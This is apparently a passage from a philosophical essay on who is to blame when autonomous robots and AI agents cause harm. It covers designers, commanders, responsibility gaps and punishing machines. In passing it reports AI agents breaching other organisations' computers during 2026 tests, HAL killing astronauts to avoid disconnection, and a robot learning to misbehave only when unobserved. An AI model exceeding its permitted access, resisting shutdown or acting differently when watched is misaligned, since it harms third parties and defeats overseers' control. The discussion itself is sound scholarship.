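A man who attacks his neighbours after years of propaganda may have a partial excuse, but the people who wrote the propaganda have none. The designer of the fighting robot is in much the same position as those writers. He wanted members of group A to get hurt, built something that would hurt them and released it. So he is to blame for the broken arm of the man in the square, whether or not the robot is also to blame.

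### Between making a weapon and inciting a crime

In some ways the designer has made a weapon. A gunsmith's customer decides whether to use the gun to hunt deer or rob a bank, but the designer himself decided how the robot would be used when he chose group A. He is more like somebody who leaves a bomb in a market. The bomber doesn't know who will walk past, just as the designer had never heard of the man in the square, but nobody thinks this makes the bomber less guilty.

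Unlike a bomb, though, the robot has wishes. Giving an agent a wish to hurt people also resembles incitement, in which one person gives another a motive for a crime. When an agitator urges a crowd to attack group A, the crowd might go home instead. Version 4 of the robot could similarly have given up its wish to fight.

But the people in the crowd had other values before the agitator spoke, and they can use those values to resist him. Version 3 had no earlier values with which to resist, so in this respect installing a want is worse than incitement. Version 1 is hardly an agent, so its designer is an attacker who has set a trap.

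### Deep Blue's designers and HAL's trainers

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spaceship's computer called HAL kills four of the five astronauts on board. In *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), later published by the MIT Press Reader as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), Dennett considered credit before blame. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their match. Dennett thought Deep Blue deserved the credit for the win, because it had found the winning moves and its designers had not. He thought we may congratulate the designers too, but only as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers when he wins.

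Dennett didn't think Deep Blue was morally responsible for anything, because it couldn't reflect on its own beliefs and desires. HAL apparently can, so Dennett took seriously the idea that HAL was to blame, and considered whether he had an excuse, such as insanity, brainwashing or duress. His test for brainwashing was whether HAL could still think for himself, which meant being open to reasons and new evidence. He also suggested that HAL's trainers might be partly at fault. HAL killed the astronauts when they were planning to disconnect him, and perhaps nobody had told him that disconnection was reversible.

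The chess example helps to show that the robot, not its designer, struck the blow. But it doesn't show that the designer's share of the blame is as small as a chess teacher's share of the credit. The teacher's share is small because the pupil did most of the work, and blame doesn't depend on work in this way. A gang leader who gives a one-word order may be as guilty as the man who spends all night carrying it out.

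Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, asked whether a machine that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for what it did. They imagined a table that controls the machine's behaviour. If nothing can modify the table, as with Version 1's targeting rules, they hold the designer fully responsible. If the machine can rewrite the whole table as it learns, they think the designer still has strong moral responsibility. This seems right for the fighting robot, even if Version 4 rewrites everything except its wish to fight, because its designer wanted it to act on that wish.

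### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that one party's moral responsibility does not shrink because another is responsible too, and quotes Michael Zimmerman's remark that it "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If so, the designer would be no less to blame if the robot turned out to be responsible as well. By contrast, if the injured man's treatment costs £9,000 and the designer pays £6,000, only £3,000 is left for anyone else to pay.

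Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each assassin is fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible, and the guilt of one doesn't excuse the other. Likewise, if Version 4 is to blame for breaking the man's arm, that doesn't excuse its designer for making it want to.

It is harder to say how much blame each person deserves when neither could have caused the harm alone. If a robot stays in its crate until a commander switches it on, its attack needs both the designer and the commander. Kiener thinks that people in this position are each responsible for the whole outcome, because no part of a death or a broken arm is due to only one of them. He accepts that their degree of responsibility may depend on how much they contributed, but philosophers disagree about how to measure contributions. If causing something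 means supplying energy, an assassin whose bullet was enough to kill contributed more than one whose bullet killed only in combination with another. The second assassin contributed more if causing something means making a difference, because a victim hit by two sufficient bullets would have died from just one.

How much the designer and the commander are to blame probably depends more on their attitudes than on how much each contributed to the harm. A designer who wanted the man to suffer is more to blame than a commander who carelessly switched the robot on, whichever theory of causation is correct.

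The designer's role can still affect how responsible the robot is. On the causal-source test, the robot may be excused if its designer keeps firm control over what it will do. But it doesn't follow that the designer is excused when the robot has more control.

### Whether a free agent breaks the chain

Some philosophers do think it excuses him. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that if an agent acts autonomously, we can't hold anyone else responsible for what it does. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made a related argument in *Causation in the Law* (1959), that a free and deliberate act by one person usually stops us from treating an earlier person's act as the cause of the harm. If someone leaves a ladder in his garden and a burglar uses it to climb through a neighbour's window, we say the burglar caused the theft.

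But suppose a woman pays a man to kill her husband. The killer acts freely and could have refused the money. Nobody thinks his freedom makes her innocent of the death. A defender of Sparrow's principle could say that she is responsible only for hiring the killer, and that he alone is responsible for the killing. But then it would be hard to explain why her guilt seems so much worse if the husband dies than if the killer takes her money and disappears.

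The owner of the ladder and the woman both did something that led to a crime by a free agent, but she wanted the crime to happen, while he had no reason to expect it. So the principle seems plausible when the free agent does something that the earlier person neither intended nor had a duty to prevent. It doesn't help the designer of the fighting robot, who intended attacks on members of group A. He would have a better case if Version 4 used its freedom to rob a bank.

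### Harms that nobody intended

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn while they work would cause harms for which we couldn't fairly hold anyone responsible. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. This seems fair because the manual lets the operator control the machine. But nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour.

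Matthias gives the example of a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. He also imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the thirty-fourth floor for half an hour. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its maker can't remove them all without stopping it from learning. He thinks programmers are becoming creators of "software organisms" whose behaviour they can't fully check.

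These examples show that nobody could have predicted the particular event, but the kind of event may still have been predictable. A company that sells a robot pet to families and lets it experiment with new ways of running should expect it to bump into children. The company could limit the robot's speed or let it experiment only in a laboratory. Matthias himself accepts in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. A responsibility gap remains only where people have taken reasonable precautions and the harm happens anyway.

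### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft does this knowingly and for a reason, not by mistake. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wants revenge for robots destroyed in battle. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each.

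- The programmer may have warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmer neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commander who sent the aircraft seems to be in the position of an officer who fires artillery knowing that some shells may go astray. But shells don't choose where to land. As weapons make more of their own choices, Sparrow thinks, it eventually becomes unfair to blame a commander for choices he didn't control.
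- The machine can't be responsible either, because Sparrow thinks that responsibility requires being a possible target of punishment, and he doubts that machines could be.

He compares such machines with child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do.

Sparrow rejects such weapons because he thinks if we kill enemy soldiers without anyone taking responsibility for their deaths, we treat them like vermin. Their families are also entitled to know who killed them and why. An army could declare that the commander will take the blame, but this would be unfair to him.

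The argument for excusing programmers applies to outcomes they could neither control nor predict. It doesn't cover the designer of the fighting robot, who predicted the attacks on group A and built the robot to carry them out. In one of the twelve situations described earlier, the robot even attacked people who had surrendered, so he can't claim to be surprised when it does that.

Sparrow's problem arises if we suppose a different designer, who wants a robot that fights only armed soldiers and spares anyone who surrenders. The robot does this in every test. Months later, after losing several other robots from its unit, it learns to strike soldiers with their hands up. Sparrow's comparison with parents is more persuasive here, though not completely. Parents normally have to let their children go, but nobody had to send this robot into a war while it was still learning, and not knowing how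 it would react was a good reason to hold it back.

### Looking for a responsible human

As Oimann and Tollon explain, Johannes Himmelreich accepts that a commander may have no control over a particular harm an autonomous weapon causes, but argues that the commander does control the risk of harm. The commander can leave the robot in its crate, or send it somewhere with no civilians. That may be enough control for the commander to be responsible.

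Sparrow could reply that taking a risk and killing prisoners are different wrongs, and that the killing is much worse. But we often hold people responsible for the results of their risks. A drunk driver who kills a cyclist is to blame for the death as well as for driving drunk, even though he didn't want to hit anyone. The driver's risk was unreasonable, though, and the commander's may not have been. If the commander had good evidence that the robot would spare prisoners, and using it saved many lives, he may have done nothing wrong by taking the risk.

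Simpson and Müller think this kind of case needn't worry us as much as Sparrow supposes. In their view, it matters most whether the weapons distribute risk fairly among the people they endanger, and the public is responsible for regulating how companies design and make them. We accept something similar with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to survive almost any flood, and if an even worse one sweeps it away, there may be nobody to blame unless the engineers used cheap steel or the inspectors never visited.

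Real accidents with computers suggest that there is usually an avoidable fault in how the machine was made or managed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine that gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a confusing display and a slow response to the first reports. Philosophers call the difficulty of picking out one guilty person in such cases the problem of many hands. But many of those involved could have acted differently, so people were still responsible.

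Trusting a machine too much can also be a fault. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two other warships nearby had identified the airliner correctly, but their captains didn't object because they thought the *Vincennes*, with its advanced Aegis defence system, had better information. If a commander pleads that he didn't know his fighting robot would attack a prisoner, we should ask whether he would have known if he had trusted it less.

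*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* adds that if people release agents for which no human can fairly be responsible, it will be because people chose to trust the algorithms and do without practices that assign responsibility. This reverses Sparrow's argument, because people who release the robot knowing that nobody would be responsible for its killings are to blame for releasing it.

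### Doubts about the gap

Other philosophers question whether the gap is real, or whether it matters. Daniel Tigard argues that technology doesn't create one. According to Oimann and Tollon, he thinks our ways of holding each other responsible are varied and flexible, and include asking someone to answer for what happened as much as demanding that someone face consequences for it. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that believers in the gap haven't explained clearly when it occurs, or why we should worry about it if it does.

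Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by a "responsibility gap". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds. There may be nobody at fault for a harm, nobody who can explain it to the victim, no official who has to account for it to the public, or nobody who sees preventing it as their job. An inquiry could provide public accountability without finding anyone at fault.

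Kiener goes further and argues that there is too much responsibility, not too little. He adapts Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but he would disrespect the child's parents if he shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer when they ask what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. In his view, it applies to anyone who causes a harm that they had a duty to guard against, whether or not they were at fault.

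On this view, the careful designer whose robot learned to strike prisoners must answer to them, and so must the testers, the commander and probably many others. Kiener has a good argument that these people shouldn't simply walk away. But Matthias and Sparrow were looking for someone to blame, and Kiener doesn't claim to have found anyone. A prisoner who has heard ten sincere explanations might still feel that something was missing. Kiener's view also depends on a disputed idea of answerability. David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the lorry driver is answerable at all, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement.

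Lawyers have more freedom, because they can decide what to count as intention. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that legal intent has never been just a description of someone's state of mind. To allocate blame and manage risk, courts infer intent from conduct, attribute one person's intent to another and sometimes rely on fictions. A court could therefore treat the robot's attack as intentional in a lawsuit without deciding whether the robot wanted anything. This could help the victim get compensation, even if it didn't settle who deserved his resentment.

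Making machines too easy to blame is also dangerous. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders propose holding artificial agents accountable, though not responsible, much as we correct a dog that damages the furniture. When an agent behaves badly, we could modify or delete it. Deborah Johnson objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this draws attention away from the people who create and use the machines. If deleting the fighting robot satisfied everyone, its designer would be free to build another.

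### One attack and four candidates

Suppose a state at war with group A wants to buy Version 4 of the fighting robot. The designer reports to the defence ministry that, in his tests, the robot attacks people who surrender. The ministry buys it anyway and doesn't pass the report on. The commander hasn't read the report, but during an exercise he sees the robot smash a dummy with its hands raised. He sends the robot to guard a bridge alone. An enemy soldier drops his rifle and puts up his hands, and the robot breaks his arm.

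| Candidate | What it controlled | What it could foresee | Blame it may deserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The robot's wish to fight; whether to sell it | Attacks on people who surrender, but not on this soldier | For the injury, which is of a kind that he wanted |
| State | Whether to buy the robot; the rules for using it; what officers knew about it | The same as the designer, because it had his report | For buying a weapon that it knew would attack prisoners, and for hiding the report |
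| Commander | Whether to send the robot; where; whether anyone stayed to stop it | A serious risk to prisoners, because of the exercise | For recklessness, and for the injury that resulted |
| Robot | The blow; whether to keep its wish to fight | The injury | For the blow, if it could see the surrender as a reason to stop |

The designer's honesty with the ministry doesn't excuse him. Sparrow thinks programmers can pass responsibility to buyers by warning them about a weapon's limitations, but the designer designed this robot to attack group A, so attacking that group isn't one of its limitations.

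The entries would change if the story were different. If the commander had missed the exercise and had good reason to trust what the ministry told him, he might deserve no blame. If the robot were Version 1, it would deserve none, but everyone else would be as much to blame as before. The state's blame is the most puzzling, because a state can act only through people. If the minister who hid the report has died, it may seem unfair to blame the present government. International law avoids this problem by making states responsible for what their armed forces do, so the state could owe the soldier compensation even if no living person deserved blame.

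Nearly everything about the bridge case would have to be different for there to be a true responsibility gap. The designer must have wanted a robot that spares prisoners and tested it well, the state must have regulated it sensibly, and the commander must have used it with care. The robot must also be unable to see why surrender matters. There may then be nobody to blame for the soldier's injury. Such a case is possible, but far from typical.

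### Who answers for machines in practice

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles which state that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The group of experts that conducts the talks has since worked on what an agreement could contain, and it is due to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. Recent drafts would require human judgement and control suited to the circumstances in which an army uses the weapon.

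A state that accepts the 2019 principle can't answer a complaint by saying that the robot did it. But the principle doesn't answer Sparrow's argument, because declaring that humans remain responsible doesn't make it fair to blame a particular officer for something he couldn't control. The demand for human control helps more. If officers really have enough control over a weapon, it will usually be fair to hold them responsible for what it does.

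AI companies faced a similar question in 2026, when agents they were testing broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI said in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Senator Josh Hawley then opened an investigation into OpenAI, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, September 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Both companies answered for what their agents had done. This is the kind of answerability that Kiener describes, and it doesn't settle whether anyone at the companies deserved blame.

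### Whether the designer also wrongs the robot

The designer has wronged the man in the square and may also have wronged the robot. The second claim makes little sense for Version 1, which has no interests that anyone could harm. It is more plausible for Versions 3 and 4, which reflect on their lives and care how they go.

Steve Petersen has defended designing artificial people who want to serve us. If a robot loves doing laundry more than anything else, he argues, we don't wrong it by letting it do our laundry, because we aren't forcing it to do anything against its will. It also can't easily complain that we should have made it with different desires, because we might then have made a different robot.

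Bartek Chomanski replied to Petersen in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019). He concedes that people designed to serve could be autonomous on some accounts, and that making them could do more good than harm. But he thinks anyone who makes a person in order to have an obedient servant shows the vice of manipulativeness. Maciej Musiał has also criticised Petersen's position.

Chomanski's objection applies easily to the fighting robot, since its designer treated it as a tool for hurting people he disliked. But objecting to the designer's character isn't quite the same as saying he wronged the robot. A father who has a child only to annoy his own parents has a bad motive, but if he brings the child up well, it is hard to say how he has wronged the child.

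The robot has a better complaint than that, and a better one than the robot that loves laundry has. Wanting to do laundry doesn't harm a robot, but wanting to fight puts it in danger and gives people good reason to hate it. It also leads the robot to do terrible things, which Version 4 might one day understand and regret. Version 3 is worse off in one way, because regret wouldn't free it from the wish to fight. It won't complain while it approves of fighting, but people can be wronged without knowing it, as Beth was when her dean had her brainwashed.

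Petersen's point about identity doesn't fully protect the designer either. Suppose the designer had already built the robot and given it a mind, and chose its attitude to group A on the last afternoon. The same robot could then have woken up with no wish to hurt anyone.

If Version 4 is a person in the morally important sense, the commander also has duties to it. Sparrow notes that this would defeat the purpose of building such machines. Armies want robots so that their own soldiers don't have to die, but these robots would be soldiers too, and their destruction should matter to us. Sending one to guard a bridge alone would need the same sort of justification as sending a human soldier.

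None of this would remove the robot's own blame. A man whose parents raised him to hate can have a serious grievance against them and still owe an apology to the stranger he attacked. If Version 4 came to regret breaking the man's arm, it could likewise both resent its designer and apologise to the man.

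## Blaming and punishing a robot

The man with the broken arm might reject an apology from the robot. He might shout at it, or demand that somebody punish or dismantle it. Dismantling could be a sensible precaution with any dangerous machine, but shouting at the robot and punishing it seem to make sense only if it can deserve blame.

### Resentment

Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for feelings such as resentment, gratitude, hurt and forgiveness, which respond to the goodwill or ill will people show each other. If a man treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. We can also have these feelings on other people's behalf, as bystanders in the square might be indignant about the broken arm.

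Fear doesn't depend on ill will. The man could fear Version 1 as he might fear a swinging crane. If he also resents it, he is treating the blow as a sign of what it thinks of him, but it doesn't think anything of him. Version 3 has considered the matter and decided that hurting people like him is worthwhile, so he has more reason to resent it.

Many philosophers think that when we blame someone, we also demand a reply. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), Gogoshin quotes Coleen Macnamara's view that a fitting target of blame must be able to respond by feeling guilty and making amends. Version 3 might understand the man's complaint and answer that it would do the same again. People often react like that too, and we still blame them. It is harder to say whether blame fits a robot that could never feel anything like guilt.

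### Being responsible and being held responsible

Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, sides with those who think that being responsible comes before being held responsible. Suppose you are on holiday in China when officials arrest you for spying and ask where you have hidden a briefcase. You say you don't know. After state television broadcasts the story, more than a billion people blame you, but you are still innocent and still don't know where the briefcase is. Champagne concludes that, likewise, everyone could blame a robot without making it responsible.

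As with the toddlers, Strawson's followers can reply that blame must also be fitting, and that the television audience's blame isn't. They can still think that the standards for fitting blame come from human relationships rather than from an independent fact about responsibility.

Champagne also describes a woman in Quebec who worked as a hospital nurse for twenty years before anyone discovered she had no nursing degree. People cared that she wasn't a real nurse, even if nobody could show she was bad at the job. But this example partly supports the other side, because a real nurse is someone the proper institution has recognised as one. If being responsible were like being a nurse, a community could decide to extend it to robots.

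In practice, both sides would ask most of the same questions about the fighting robot, such as whether it understands what it did. They would be more likely to disagree about two robots that behaved identically if only one was conscious.

### Sparrow's argument from punishment

Sparrow argues that robots can't be responsible because nobody could punish them. His argument has roughly these steps:

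1. If an agent is morally responsible, it is an appropriate target for blame or praise, and therefore for punishment or reward.
2. An agent can't be an appropriate target for punishment unless we can at least imagine punishing it.
3. Punishment has to make its target suffer.
4. For the foreseeable future, robots won't be able to suffer in the relevant way.
5. So for the foreseeable future, robots can't be morally responsible.

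Sparrow accepts that we could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. He argues that this would be punishment only if, on learning that the robot was innocent, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. We would not feel this if the robot had only missed an evening of online chess.

One objection is that some guilty people escape punishment, for example by dying before the police find them. Sparrow answers that it only has to make sense to punish them, whether or not anybody can.

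A harder case is a man who can no longer feel pain or distress because of a brain injury but still understands what he is doing. He kills his aunt for her money. It would be surprising if his inability to suffer made him innocent. Sparrow could say that we can still imagine this man suffering, but we can imagine a robot suffering too, so the robot would also pass that test. The man would fail a stricter test that required the agent to actually be able to suffer.

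Sparrow says his argument applies to rewards as well. If so, a robot that couldn't enjoy a reward couldn't deserve praise for shielding the woman from the brick. But someone who rescues a stranger with no interest in a reward can still deserve praise.

The step from blame to punishment is therefore doubtful. Even if nobody can punish a robot, its attack may still express contempt, and we may be right to think badly of it for that. In Watson's terms, Sparrow's argument may show that the robot isn't accountable for the attack, but it doesn't show that the attack isn't attributable to the robot.

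We also fine companies, as Tigard notes in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), though a company is unlikely to respond to a fine in the way Sparrow requires. The comparison with a robot is limited, because a fine costs the company's owners money and may frighten its managers. If the fighting robot has no feelings, it doesn't suffer when we lock it up. Champagne thinks this matters a great deal, because he suspects that values come from having a body that can perish and therefore something to lose.

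### Machine guilt

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that we might have reason to punish military robots even if they never feel pain. To do their job, such robots would have to tell soldiers from civilians, and they would sometimes get it wrong. People learn from moral mistakes partly by being criticised and feeling guilty, so Cogley proposes giving robots a state that serves the same purpose, which he calls machine guilt.

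To have guilt, a robot must be able to represent that it did something wrong and how serious the wrong was. These representations must then cause it to revise its views about what it may do. The guilt doesn't need to feel unpleasant. Cogley points out that even human beings can have the sensation of pain without finding it unpleasant.

He thinks a robot like this could deserve blame. When we blame an agent, we mark its action as wrong, so blame fits an agent that has acted wrongly. We also ask the wrongdoer to admit the fault, so blame fits an agent that can do this and tell us how it is changing. The robot would be responsible only for the kind of decisions it had learned to make, since a machine that learns to recognise surrendering soldiers may have learned nothing about other matters, such as fairness between teachers and students.

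One worry is that machine guilt may be too easy to have. When you mark an email from your bank as wrongly filtered, a spam filter registers an error and adjusts itself. If it gives more weight to mistakes about banks than about shoe shops, it even has a crude measure of how serious a mistake is. Yet nobody thinks it deserves blame. Cogley would reply that a spam filter isn't sensitive to moral considerations. But then his argument depends mostly on that sensitivity, and much less on the ability to correct errors.

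Machine guilt would also have different effects in the four versions of the fighting robot. Version 1 could not revise its rules in response. An engineer could make Version 2's reward fall whenever people shouted at it, but it might just learn to attack when nobody was around to shout. Version 3 could conclude that it had been wrong to break the man's arm, but it would still want to fight. Only Version 4 could lose its wish to fight as a result of understanding what was wrong with the attack.

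### What punishment is for

Whether there is any reason to punish the robot depends on what punishment is meant to achieve. The table applies four common aims to a Version 3 that has no feelings.

| Aim | What it requires | Could punishing Version 3 achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution: giving wrongdoers what they deserve | A guilty agent, and a penalty that is bad for it | Only if frustrating its wishes is bad for it |
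| Deterrence: discouraging future wrongs | Others who learn of the penalty and want to avoid it | Perhaps, if other robots or their designers do |
| Reform: making the wrongdoer better | An agent that can change in response | It might change its conduct, but not its wish to fight |
| Condemnation: declaring that the act was wrong | An audience, and ideally a wrongdoer, that can understand the message | Yes, though it may disagree |

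Sparrow thinks that retribution and deterrence both seem to require suffering, but that reform may not. Deterrence probably doesn't require it either. If a robot wants to keep fighting and knows that attacking a prisoner will get it locked in a shed, it has a reason to leave prisoners alone, even if it would feel nothing there.

Retribution is harder. Some philosophers think a person's life goes badly when their desires go unfulfilled, whatever the person feels. On that view, locking up Version 3 would be bad for it, because it couldn't fight, and fighting is what it cares about. But many victims would find this a poor substitute for remorse.

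Cogley admits that punishment in the strict sense has to harm someone, so he uses "punishment*" for similar treatment of a robot that can't be seriously harmed, such as disabling it in a way that expresses condemnation. If human punishment is justified because it deters people, restores trust or teaches them to behave better, he thinks punishment* could be justified that way too, and more easily, since nobody would get hurt. If we would miss the suffering only because we enjoy seeing it, he thinks that counts against our enjoyment.

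A retributivist would object that this leaves out the main reason for making wrongdoers suffer, which is that they deserve it, whether or not anyone enjoys watching. Cogley mentions serious doubts about retributivism, but his argument depends on those doubts being right. Anyone who thinks a murderer should suffer even when it would do nobody any good will not accept punishment* as a replacement.

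Cogley also considers why anyone should punish* robots when engineers could program them to correct themselves as soon as someone points out a mistake. He concedes that we might not need to punish* them. The remaining reason would be what punishment* expresses to other people, and he thinks it could show enemies that we take their lives seriously. But a prisoner's family might find it insulting if the army dismantled a machine as punishment*, particularly if the army then replaced it with another.

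### Rewriting the robot's wants

If engineers delete the wish to fight from the robot's memory, they could be repairing the robot, treating it or punishing it, depending on the robot and on why they do it. Repair means getting a machine to work as it should, treatment is normally for the patient's benefit, and punishment is a penalty for something the agent did.

For Version 1, rewriting the rules is a repair, though an odd one, because the robot was working exactly as its designer wanted. Giving Version 2 a new reward is more like retraining a dangerous dog. With Version 4, the engineers could explain what was wrong with the attack and ask whether it wanted their help. If it agreed because it had come to regret its wish to fight and wanted to be rid of it quickly, the change would be much like treatment.

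Version 3 wouldn't agree, because it approves of its wish. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) discusses a household robot that wrecks the furniture between chores. He thinks its owner may install something that stops it whenever it begins to do this, because that prevents only wrongdoing. If the owner has to switch the robot off for the repair, Hooker thinks a fully autonomous robot would consent, as people consent to surgery, because it couldn't do its duty without the repair.

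That reasoning allows an engineer to stop Version 3's arm whenever it is about to hit a harmless person, but it is less clear whether the engineer may also replace Version 3's values. Hooker assumes that a truly autonomous agent acts ethically, so its consent is easy to predict. But Version 3 would not consent unless it were a different sort of agent. If fighting is central to everything it cares about, replacing its values might be closer to executing it and giving its body to another robot.

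Hooker would avoid asking whether any of this is deserved. He thinks that outside causes determine what every agent does, and that we should drop the idea of responsibility and look for incentives that work. This view easily justifies stopping the robot, but it can't explain why the injured man wants an acknowledgement as well as a safer robot. If engineers deleted the robot's wish to fight and it then apologised, he might reasonably wonder whether the apology came from the agent that had hurt him.

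### The retribution gap

In 2016, John Danaher described a problem he called the retribution gap, which is related to the responsibility gap. As Cogley presents his argument, people have an innate desire to punish wrongdoers who deserve it. When a robot does something terrible, they will still want to punish someone, but the robot won't seem to deserve it, and there may be no guilty human either.

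Danaher worries that people will then look for a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing wrong. He also thinks that if many demands for retribution go unmet, support for retributive punishment in general could weaken. Cogley suggests that this might be a good thing.

The attack in the square leaves no such gap as long as people can punish the designer, who wanted it. A gap is more likely when careful people have built a robot that goes wrong. One proposal is to make commanders strictly liable, so that they are penalized for any improper harm their robots cause. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have suggested a "blank check", by which a person agrees in advance to take the blame. Either arrangement would provide somebody to punish and might make commanders more cautious. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a commander guilty, just as a mother who offers to go to prison in place of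 her son doesn't become guilty of his crime.

Cogley also replies to Danaher that people may be happy to punish robots. Psychologists have found that people tend to see robots as able to act but not to feel, and that the more able to act something seems, the more people think it deserves punishment for wrongdoing. Cogley adds that designers could satisfy the desire for retribution just by making robots look like moral agents. That would close Danaher's gap, which is about what people want, but it wouldn't produce anyone who deserved punishment.

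### Robots in the moral community

Gogoshin argues that some robots could be morally responsible even though they lack feelings and don't act for moral reasons. Gogoshin starts from Strawson's idea that responsible agents are those who can meet a society's basic demands, and then asks what our practices of praise and blame require.

Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend resents it, and the man, who dislikes being resented, keeps his next promise. Gogoshin points out that the resentment gave him an extra reason to behave better, but breaking the promise was wrong regardless, and he may now keep promises only to avoid unpleasantness. Since we can't see people's motives, we usually accept good behaviour without asking about them. Gogoshin concludes that an agent is responsible if it can reliably follow moral norms,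 and that a robot that can do this would belong to the moral community.

This limited membership doesn't give the robot the rights that people have because they can feel, or imply that it has moral autonomy. Gogoshin also accepts that a robot can't feel guilty or receive forgiveness in the ordinary way, so blaming it could leave what Dina Babushkina calls a "blame vacuum". The proposed solution is for institutions to make amends on the robot's behalf, as they might for people who can't do so themselves.

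One objection is that people do care about motives, as Strawson's example of the trodden hand shows. We may judge behaviour because it is our best evidence of someone's attitudes, just as a doctor who can observe only a patient's fever may use it to find out about an infection.

Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that responsibility requires. Her view also has the strange consequence that Version 3 may escape responsibility if it attacks every member of group A it can reach. And because the norms are those of the agent's own society, a robot built in a country that hated group A might count as following moral norms better than most citizens do.

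According to Gogoshin, Tigard uses David Shoemaker's theory, which divides responsibility into three kinds. Attributability depends on an agent's character, answerability on its judgements about reasons, and accountability on its regard for others. A machine could then be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. Version 3 seems answerable because it can say why it thinks fighting is worthwhile, but it is doubtful that it is accountable to group A if it is incapable of any regard for them.

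Champagne warns that the part of a robot that explains its actions may be separate from the part that produces them, and that engineers may have designed the explaining part to win people's trust. If Version 3 said it had hit the man to protect group B, but a separate system chose its targets, we would learn little from its answer about why it hit him. So Version 3 is answerable only if the reasons it gives are the reasons it acted on.

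In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard says that robots are not similar enough to people to be responsible in all the ways that people can, and that responsibility belongs mainly to human communities, which now include artificial agents. This view is easier to accept than Gogoshin's, but it leaves more open, because we might ask the robot to explain itself and try to correct it without deciding whether it deserves our resentment.

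### How people assign blame

In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 undergraduates play a scavenger hunt with a humanlike robot called Robovie. According to the University of Washington, each student had two minutes to find things in a room and would win $20 for finding seven. They all succeeded, but Robovie insisted they had found only five. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame. Cogley adds that none of the students thought a vending machine would be accountable at all, while most thought a human would be fully accountable.

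*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) summarises two later experiments. Stuart and Kneer asked people about a decision to use a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. People placed some blame on a robot that made this decision, but less than on a human or a company. Monroe and colleagues compared five kinds of agent that broke various norms. People blamed an ordinary human and a cyborg the most, and rated an advanced robot's blame near the middle of the scale.

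Ladak and colleagues then compared 14 real AI systems with 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a company and an adult human. They analysed answers from 975 people in the United States, each of whom saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 of the 26. Participants rated how wrong it would be for each thing to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The researchers averaged the two ratings into a moral agency score from 0 to 100.

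An adult human scored 94.3 and a plate 9.3. The AI systems' scores ranged from 23.2 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 54.6 for a Tesla with Full Self-Driving. The Tesla scored about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT about the same as a cat. These scores don't measure blame alone, since one of the questions was about how wrong it would be to cause harm. The car may have scored highly partly because people can easily imagine it killing someone.

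The study also complicates Cogley's claim that people punish whatever seems able to act. Participants rated Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, highest of the AI systems for planning and self-control but fairly low for moral agency. Across the AI systems, seeming able to feel pain or pleasure predicted a higher moral agency score about as strongly as seeming able to plan. So people may partly share Sparrow's view that responsibility is connected to suffering.

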